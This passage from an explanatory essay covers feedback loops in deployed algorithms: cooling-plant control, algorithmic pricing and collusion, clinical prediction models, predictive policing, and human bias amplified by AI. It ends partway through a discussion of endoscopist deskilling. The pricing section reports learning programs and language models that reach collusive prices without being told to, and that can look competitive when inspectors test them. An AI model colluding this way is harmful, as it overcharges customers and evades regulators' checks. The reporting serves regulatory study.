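2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 readings that had to stay within limits of their own. The program discarded any combination likely to break one.
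3. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty if the networks disagreed about it. Occasionally it favoured combinations on which they disagreed, to find out what would happen.
4. The building's management system checked the choice and could change it before passing it on.

The program considered only settings within the set limits, so those limits were certain to hold. The limits on readings would hold only if the predictions were right. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that readings would stay within their limits, so they accepted small violations and made manual adjustments when necessary.

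Each day, the program retrained on all the data collected so far, including the results of its earlier choices. If it had always chosen the settings it predicted were best, it would have had no data on the others, just as a bank has repayment data only on the loans it grants. The occasional exploratory choices in the third step provide the missing data, and they are easier to justify in a cooling plant than in lending.

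To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the program and the existing controller, which followed rules written by engineers. Comparing one month with the next could be worthless because weather and demand affect energy use so much. Alternating daily meant that both controllers ran in similar weather and, because a week has an odd number of days, that each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. On the program's days, energy use was about 9 percent lower at one site and 13 percent lower at the other.

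This experiment directly compares the program with a working alternative, which few studies of feedback do, but it has two possible gaps. The first is interference between days. A building stores heat in its walls and water, so a controller that left the building warm in the evening would leave the other controller more cooling to do the next morning. The second is that the program's score counted only the electricity used by the cooling plant. Slightly warmer water could reduce that figure but make the building's fans use more electricity to deliver the same comfort, which the score would not include. The limits on readings make this less likely but do not rule it out.

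### Habits that take longer than the trial

Switching a controller on and off reveals effects that appear and disappear quickly. A ring-road run lasted seven to ten minutes, and the results for the single Toyota cover 40 minutes of one morning, so the trials were too short for slower changes in behavior to happen. Commuters who met such cars every day might learn that the cars leave large gaps, and might then move into those gaps more often. Smoother traffic might also attract people who now travel earlier or take the train, until the road is as full as before.

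Switching a building daily between the program and another controller can hide slow changes, even if the experiment runs for years. Suppose the program keeps offices slightly warmer, and the staff buy desk fans. They will probably use the fans on the other controller's days too, so the extra electricity cancels out in the comparison. To detect it, the researchers would have to leave one building under the program for a whole summer and compare it with a similar building that never had it.

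## Pricing algorithms and the prices they respond to

A seller's price affects what its rivals charge, whereas a cooling plant does not affect the weather it responds to. If the rivals use pricing software, their prices can change within minutes. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road might each use a program that adjusts its station's price based on the station's own sales and the price across the road. Each program's output soon becomes the other's input. Power markets contain a similar loop, except that the automated responses to price come from buyers.

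The two programs could undercut each other until both stations earn very little. They could also settle on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody programmed them to and the owners have never spoken. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, though many use the term only if something deters each seller from cutting its price, such as the prospect of a price war.

### Two learning programs in a simulated market

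Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Each firm set its price with a program that could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

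The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the prisoner's dilemma test. Each kept a table of 3,375 estimated long-run profits, one for every price it could charge after every pair of prices from the previous period. After each period, the program moved the entry for its latest choice towards the profit it had just earned plus 95 percent of the best estimate for the situation it was now in. It chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on the table. It started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate with the other program.

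Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The measure is the share of the extra profit from full collusion that the firms captured, so it is 0 under competition and 100 percent under full collusion. It averaged 85 percent in the main experiment and between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings. A monopoly in this market earns about 50 percent more than two competitors combined, so at 85 percent each firm's profit was roughly 44 percent above the competitive level.

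To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it choose freely again. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the other program responded with a price of about 1.54, whether the first cut had been large or small. A cut of 0.04 therefore led to a cut about six times as large. Both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the firm that made it, typically reducing its long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent.

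Programs priced close to the competitive level if they had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a price cut, or if they gave little weight to future profits. Adding firms reduced the profit gain but did not eliminate it. The gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

### Whether price wars keep prices high

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and also found high prices, with a price war after a forced price cut. They then tested the finished strategies with learning switched off and concluded that the price war deters only a cut that no profit-maximising firm would choose. They argue that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable cuts. The Q-learning program that Krueger and colleagues tested kept cooperating in a similar way.

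The original results leave some room for this explanation. Each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's in only about half of the main experiment's sessions, although the profit a program missed averaged just 0.2 percent.

Results from newer algorithms are mixed. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a method that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In 36 percent of his simulations, price wars made it unprofitable for a firm to cut its price for one period. When price wars did not sustain the high prices, a firm could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by cutting its price. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes programs that sustain high prices through reward and punishment.

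Customers pay too much in either case, but a regulator searching for collusion needs to know what to look for. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can last without punishment, so a test that looks for price wars could miss these high prices. And if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a price war in a test does not prove that price wars keep prices high.

### How long the programs need

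Calvano and colleagues found that, with settings in the middle of the range they tried, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that would be about eight years. Profits started to rise much earlier, but the long settling time is still a serious objection to applying the result to real shops.

A firm could train its program in a simulator before using it, but what a program learns with one competitor is of limited use with another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new competitors, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The gain then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the time they had originally taken. An inspector who tested a program soon after it was paired with a new competitor would therefore see prices much closer to the competitive level than the prices it would later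 set.

Frick's algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at one change every five minutes. Language models may need far fewer periods, because they already have general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a similar simulated market. They instructed the models to seek profit but did not tell them to collude. The models reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, which is less than a year of daily price changes. Small differences in the wording of the instructions, which a manager might think harmless, substantially affected how high the prices went.

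### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, so researchers and competitors' pricing software can track them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this database to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures for each station: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the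 summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy the software when its margins were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore based their estimates on decisions by brand headquarters, which may help their stations pay for new technology. They could not observe those decisions directly, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. This share helps predict whether a particular station adopts, but it should have little to do with changes in that station's neighbourhood.

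Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, give its main figures in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. A station's margin is the difference between its price and its costs.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All markets, average effect of adoption | up roughly 15% |
| One station, no local competitor | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
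| Two or three stations, all adopt | up almost 40% |

In an earlier version from 2020, Assad and her co-authors estimated the increase at 9 percent outside monopoly markets and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The pattern across markets was the same in both versions, but the size of the effect evidently depends on details of the method. In the 2020 version, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, so a competition authority that compared prices after six months would have found no effect.

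### What the German prices can and cannot test

The comparison between markets is most useful for answering the objection that margins rose simply because the software forecasts demand better. Better forecasts should also help stations with no competitors and single adopters whose rivals still set prices by hand, but neither group's margins rose. Anyone who attributes the increase to forecasting has to explain why margins rise only once every local rival has the software too.

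The same comparison helps with a weakness in using headquarters decisions. A brand that adopts the software may change something else at the same time, such as its supply contracts, which could raise margins by itself. But such a change would probably have raised margins at the brand's monopoly stations too.

The objection that adoption is inferred is harder to answer. A new manager who changes prices more often and watches rivals more closely could produce two breaks in the same month without any new software. The concentration of breaks in 2017 makes this an unlikely explanation for most of them, but price data cannot confirm what any one station installed. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software. This would also establish whether competing stations use the same program, in which case one supplier may be coordinating them, or different programs that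 have adapted to each other.

Pricing algorithms can also increase competition. In the German data, margins rose where all stations adopted the algorithms, so any such benefit was smaller than the harm. Other markets may use different algorithms, with different effects. *Learning to Charge More* cites simulations in which programs that learned only from the prices they had charged kept prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also estimated what other prices would have earned priced competitively. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

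The price data cannot fully explain how the margins rose. After adoption, stations in fully automated markets were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This fits the theory that fast retaliation makes price cuts pointless, but the stations could also be matching cuts to keep their customers, which is normal competitive behaviour.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators demand a firm's program and test it in a replica of its market, which was never possible with a human manager. Their experiment with new partners suggests that investigators would also need the rivals' programs, because a program that had learned to keep prices high with one competitor might look harmless when tested against another.

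### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the plaintiffs in several lawsuits, competing landlords gave the company private information about their rents, discounts and vacancies, and its software used that information to recommend rents to all of them. The recommendations affected the rents in new leases, and those leases became data for later recommendations.

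If the allegations are true, this loop does not depend on programs learning to coordinate by trial and error, because one company advises many competitors. The objection that such learning is too slow is therefore weak here. Better forecasting is a more serious alternative explanation, since data on rivals' leases would help any program predict demand. But National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) reported that the US Department of Justice also alleged that the software had features designed to limit rent decreases. Those features are harder to explain as forecasting.

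The Department sued in August 2024 and reached a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, which a federal judge in North Carolina approved in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that, among the main terms, RealPage must stop using competitors' private information when it recommends a rent and stop training its models on data from active leases. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* adds that some of the training data must be at least a year old, that a monitor will check compliance, and that RealPage pays no fine. The ban on using competitors' private information removes a fast way for one landlord's rents to affect another's. The age limit delays the effect through training data but does not prevent it, because rents that the software influenced this year could still train a later model.

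On 1 October 2026, the North Carolina court refused to dismiss state governments' claims against RealPage (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). Nine states are suing, according to Oregon Business Report's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026). In a separate case in Tennessee, a judge gave final approval on 15 October to settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the claims against it continue. A court in Washington, D.C., has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's lawsuit.

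The Tennessee settlement money will be divided partly according to estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market. These estimates are a basis for dividing the fund, not a court's finding about how the software affected rents. A study like the German one would be stronger evidence if researchers could compare areas where all the large landlords used the software with areas where only some did.

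A ruling against RealPage would not solve the petrol station problem. The case rests on an alleged exchange of private information between competitors, and *Learning to Charge More* explains that US law generally permits firms to coordinate without communicating. Two stations would probably be acting legally if their separate programs read only public prices and learned to keep prices high.

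## Hospital and police records shaped by the system's own predictions

The German price database records what each petrol station charged, whether a person or an algorithm set the price. Hospital and police records are harder to interpret because a prediction can change the outcome that people later use to check it, or determine whether anyone records an outcome at all. A doctor who sees a warning may treat the patient differently, and a police officer can record a drug deal only on a street she patrols.

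### A harmful model that looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It decides to keep the treatment for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients with them no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, and in the example radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones. The hospital now gives radiotherapy only to patients who don't benefit from it.

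The table uses invented numbers for 200 patients.

| | Before the model: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model separates two groups, here survivors and patients who die. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In the table, 20 more patients die, all from the group with the worse prediction, so the AUC rises. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

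Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. The model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, the hospital treated everyone or no one; afterwards, it treats only one group. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* if a group's outcomes get worse. If the hospital treats the patients with the better outlook, and the treatment makes neither group worse, the model is self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the hospital uses it to take an effective treatment away from a group. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on old records, so a model that scored well in validation can still be harmful.

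Checking the model's *calibration*, meaning whether its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, would reveal a change in this example, because the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not affected outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where the treatment has no effect.

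But many hospitals would retrain a poorly calibrated model. It would then predict 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumours, which would restore its calibration and make withholding radiotherapy look even more reasonable. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hypothetical hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital excludes such patients for five years, and the retrained model then predicts 0 percent. Further retraining would leave that prediction unchanged, so the model is performatively stable for these patients. If ECMO improved in the meantime, their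 records would not show it, because none of them received it.

Both cases are invented, but doctors do use predictions this way. For example, van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help. Withholding treatment is good care if the treatment really is futile for those patients. A survival prediction alone can't establish this, because a patient with a poor outlook can still benefit.

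### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful warning can lower a model's measured accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Suppose it flags 100 of 200 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would develop low blood pressure. Doctors give the flagged patients fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 20 of them develop it. The treatment prevented 30 cases, but 80 of the 100 warnings now look like false alarms, compared with 50 if nobody had acted. The AUC, which measures how well the model separates patients who develop low blood pressure from those who don't, falls from 0.74 to 0.60. A manager who saw only these figures might switch the model off.

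Nobody can tell from a single patient's record whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, a hospital can interpret a change in AUC if it knows whom it treated before and whom it treats now.

| Patients treated with the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
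| High risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Good chance of a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Good chance of a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Most real hospitals treated some patients and not others before they had a model, so the table does not apply to them directly. It does show that a rule such as "withdraw the model if accuracy drops" could remove helpful models and keep harmful ones.

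Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could change how people interpret poor results such as those of the first Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a study at a large academic centre found that the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays. Successful treatment could explain some of this, but probably not all. If the model actually detected 80 of every 100 cases, treatment after its alerts would have had to prevent 70 of those 80 for it to appear to miss two thirds, leaving 10 detected and 20 missed. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often doctors follow a model's advice. If they rarely do, prevention can't be the reason for its poor score.

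### Sepsis alerts in use

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version of the Epic model while four US health systems were using it. This version scores each patient every 15 minutes, and 731 hospitals had it by August 2025. Across 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 among the health systems. With the alert threshold set to detect 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

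These scores may be too high, because the alerts can affect which patients count as having sepsis. The study counted a patient as a case if there were signs of organ failure and staff had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the alert then counts as a correct prediction of sepsis, which raises measured accuracy. An alert can also lead to early treatment that prevents organ failure. It then counts as a false alarm, which lowers measured accuracy. The AUC reflects only the combined result of these two effects.

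Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy, but give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch to the new model, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. The second reason is stronger, although it also means the old alerts could have influenced the earlier rate. The rate could also have stayed steady while testing changed, if staff ordered more cultures for flagged patients and fewer for others.

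The same problem may bias the comparison between the two versions in the new model's favour. The old model ran silently, so only the new model's alerts could prompt the tests and antibiotics that defined a case. The old model's AUC was lower at every site, between 0.65 and 0.84. Running both silently would have been fairer, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Counting deaths avoids the problem of defining sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes two studies of other sepsis alerts. In one, after adjustment, hospital deaths were 18.7 percent lower when staff confirmed a patient's alert within three hours than when they did not. But staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or when a shift has enough nurses, and both can affect survival. In the other, deaths after a hospital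 introduced its system were 17 percent lower than a forecast that accounted for the mix of patients, the season and longer trends. This is better evidence of benefit, although something else may have changed at the same time. Neither study randomly assigned patients or wards to the alerts.

Only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for monitoring after deployment, according to research cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from the FDA and its European counterpart focuses mostly on predictive performance, which can rise when a model does harm.

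### Retraining on patients whom an earlier model helped

When doctors save a patient after a warning, the record shows someone who had alarming test results and survived. A model retrained on many such records may learn that those results are less dangerous than they are. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a 2023 simulation of this problem by Akhil Vaid and colleagues. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions at two institutions, one in New York and one in Boston, with models that predicted death or acute kidney injury. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

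- *Retraining*: a hospital used a model that predicted death, then retrained it once. The model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- *A new model after an old one*: a hospital used a kidney injury model, then built a model to predict death from the resulting records. The new model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity.
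- *Two models at once*: a hospital used both models together. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

HealthDay reports that the specificity figures assume models that still detect 90 percent of deaths, so the retrained models do worse by raising more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 patients survive and the original model correctly leaves 700 of them unflagged. After retraining, that number would fall to between 427 and 637, and false alarms would rise from 300 to between 363 and 573.

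The second situation is probably the hardest for a hospital to notice. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths it would have led to, and the people who build the new model may not know that the kidney model influenced their data. When two models run at once, a doctor who changes a patient's care in response to one prediction can make the other out of date within hours.

Vaid and colleagues used real admissions but simulated doctors' responses to the predictions. The size of the losses therefore depends on assumptions about how often doctors act and how much their actions help.

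In another simulation, retraining improved accuracy. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on emergency department records from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months. This result is compatible with Vaid and colleagues' simulation, in which earlier predictions caused the drift. The emergency department model was tested on past records, which its predictions could not influence, so its drift had other causes. Most of the decline in its performance came between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic.

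A hospital that wants to retrain safely therefore needs to know which patients' care a prediction influenced. Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking this promptly. Leaving those patients out of the training data would only partly solve the problem, because they are mostly the sickest, and the new model would have few severe cases to learn from. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. To build these, researchers need data on similar patients who received different treatments, ideally from randomised trials. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a more basic test of whether a model's predictions affect outcomes at all, using a set number of cases. A hospital could repeat the test regularly, since the result may change.

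### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Police records depend even more directly on earlier decisions, because officers find crime only in the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

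1. The program draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If she finds one, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in A, two of the three balls are then red, and A gets two thirds of the patrols. If she finds the next crime there too, A gets three quarters. The split eventually settles, but chance determines where. With this starting point, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

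A longer record reduces the role of luck but preserves any existing imbalance. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in A, then A's share will usually settle between 50 and 70 percent. Choosing a district by coin toss each day would reveal that crime is equal, because officers would visit both districts equally often, but the program's method never reveals this.

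Ensign and colleagues prove that when two districts' crime rates differ, the one with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are 10 and 11 percent. This can take a very long time, however. Suppose each district starts with ten recorded crimes. If chance is ignored, the model's equations imply that the higher-crime district will have twice as many recorded crimes as the other only after about 30,000 crimes have been recorded in total, which would take a single officer some 800 years. Luck in the first few months would matter far more. The imbalance grows faster if there are more patrols, if the crime rates differ more, or if the program discards old records, which gives each new record more influence.

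### The Oakland simulations

According to Ensign and colleagues, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated in 2016 what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the program PredPol to find drug crime. PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes that cause aftershocks, so each recorded crime raises the predicted rate nearby for a while. Lum and Isaac combined real police records with an artificial population whose drug use matched public health surveys. When they fed the crimes that patrols discovered back into the program, it kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true crime rate.

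Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The neighbourhood with the most police records had 609 recorded incidents, and one chosen at random had 7. Yet estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first, with 3.69 incidents a day compared with 2.36. If officers were assigned in proportion to drug use, 61 percent would go to the first neighbourhood. In simulations of 1,000 days, in which each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, the model eventually assigned all of them there. The result was the same when the random neighbourhood was replaced by the one with the second most records, although the first neighbourhood's proportionate share would then be 56.7 percent.

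Whether sending all patrols to one district is a mistake depends on the police's goal. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with a tenth of the crime should get a tenth of the patrols. A police chief who wanted to make as many drug arrests as possible might be happy to send everyone to the neighbourhood with the most drug use. But the urn model would not reliably identify that neighbourhood, because a few chance discoveries of crime or a long history of patrols can also lead it to favour a district.

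Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a crime no matter where officers are patrolling. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first neighbourhood about 66 percent of patrols when the correct share is 61 percent. In the other comparison, it gives 60 percent when the correct share is 56.7 percent. Both results are far closer to the correct share than 100 percent would be. The formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols do not affect how much they report. Ensign and colleagues doubt these assumptions, and in their simulations of PredPol itself, runaway feedback still seemed possible with many reported crimes.

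One proposed correction leaves the prediction program unchanged. When an officer finds a crime, the police add it to the data with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, officers find 90 in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10 percent of A's crimes and 90 percent of B's leaves about 9 from each, in line with their equal crime rates. In simulations, this moved both the urn model and PredPol towards the correct split, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

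The correction discards most of the data from the heavily patrolled district and relies on officers finding crime at its true rate. If they searched people more often in A than B, the corrected records would still exaggerate crime in A. The urn model also omits deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers should find less of it where they patrol most, which would be damping feedback.

### A field trial in Los Angeles

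The Oakland results come from simulations. In a field trial, police in Los Angeles alternated at random between patrol maps from PredPol's algorithm and maps drawn by their own analysts. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found that the share of arrests by racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison more reliable than one between different cities or years.

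The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did over that period. It can't show whether both were biased. It was also a poor test of slow feedback, because both methods used the city's crime records and any distortion that built up there could affect both. The maps also targeted burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so the urn model would predict weaker feedback for these crimes than for drug crime.

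Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol's maker, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. A better test of the feedback loop would follow the same districts for several years and compare police records with a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

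### Outcomes that nobody sees

The prediction changes what happens to the patient in the sepsis example, whereas in the urn model the crime rate stays the same and the prediction only determines which crimes enter the record. Researchers call the second problem *selective labels*, meaning that an outcome is known only when an earlier decision allowed someone to observe it. Both problems can occur in lending, where interest rates affect repayment and refused applicants have no repayment record.

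Ensign and colleagues point out that a program that predicts reoffending has the same gap, because researchers learn only whether released prisoners reoffend. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's data. A judge sees in court that 50 of them have a supportive family and releases only those. Five of them, or 10 percent, reoffend. Half of the other 50 would have reoffended if released, but they are in custody. A model trained on the released defendants would predict a 10 percent risk for all 100. If the court relied on the model and released everyone, 30 would reoffend.

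Tests on past records would not reveal the error, because those records also cover only people the judge released. The cooling plant program filled a similar gap by occasionally trying settings it was unsure about, but a court can't release people at random to see what they do. It may be able to use differences between judges instead. If cases go to judges at random and some judges release more people than others, the more lenient judges' records will include outcomes for some defendants a stricter judge would have detained.

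## How staff and organisations change as they rely on AI

A judge or doctor who works with a model's advice for years may start to make different decisions even without it. This matters because many AI systems learn from people's decisions and organisations rely on the same people to catch the systems' mistakes. Experiments have directly measured changes in people's judgement. Results from hospital studies conflict on whether staff lose skill, and claims about whole institutions are still mostly inference and conjecture.

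### A small bias, amplified and handed back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

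The network probably amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were unreliable. Only 63 percent were right, and when pictures don't reliably predict their labels, a model can score better by favouring the more common label. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a network on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad". The best strategy with such labels is to answer "more sad" every time, and the network did. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

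New participants then judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Other groups did the same with answers from people, or were misled about where the answers came from. The table shows how often each group chose "more sad" before seeing the other answer, in the first and last of six blocks of trials.

| Source of the other answer | What participants believed | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
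|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | Network | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | People | about 51% on average, no significant change | | 11.3% |

Participants gave up their own answer far more often when they believed the other answer came from an AI, even if a person had given it. Their own bias grew most when the answers came from the AI and they knew it. This is partly because the human answers were less biased (55 percent of them were "more sad"), so participants had less bias to pick up.

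The experiment followed the bias through only one pass. A 3-point bias in the first group became an 11-point bias in the last block of another group, which would be a gain of almost 4. But nobody retrained the network on the new answers, so further growth is an inference. The participants also had little besides the network's answers to learn from, whereas a doctor may later see a laboratory result. Without AI, the first group's bias shrank with practice, from 6.7 points in the first block to 1.9 in the rest.

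Working with a program can make people's own judgements more biased or more accurate. In one task, 120 participants estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. When they worked with a program that overestimated the share by 25 percentage points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 points beforehand. In a separate group of 50, who used only that program and for longer, the average bias was 5 points. An accurate program reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The accurate and biased programs influenced participants equally, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less.

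Glickman and Sharot also tested images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for a financial manager, 85 percent of the pictures showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who were shown abstract patterns did not change their choices.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

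These experiments lasted for a few hundred judgements at most. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who averaged almost 28 years' experience (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

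In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI program that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the program arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

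Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the program and were less attentive without it. There are other explanations:

- *Workload*: examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that tired or hurried doctors may simply have found less. The records did not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have helped to test this.
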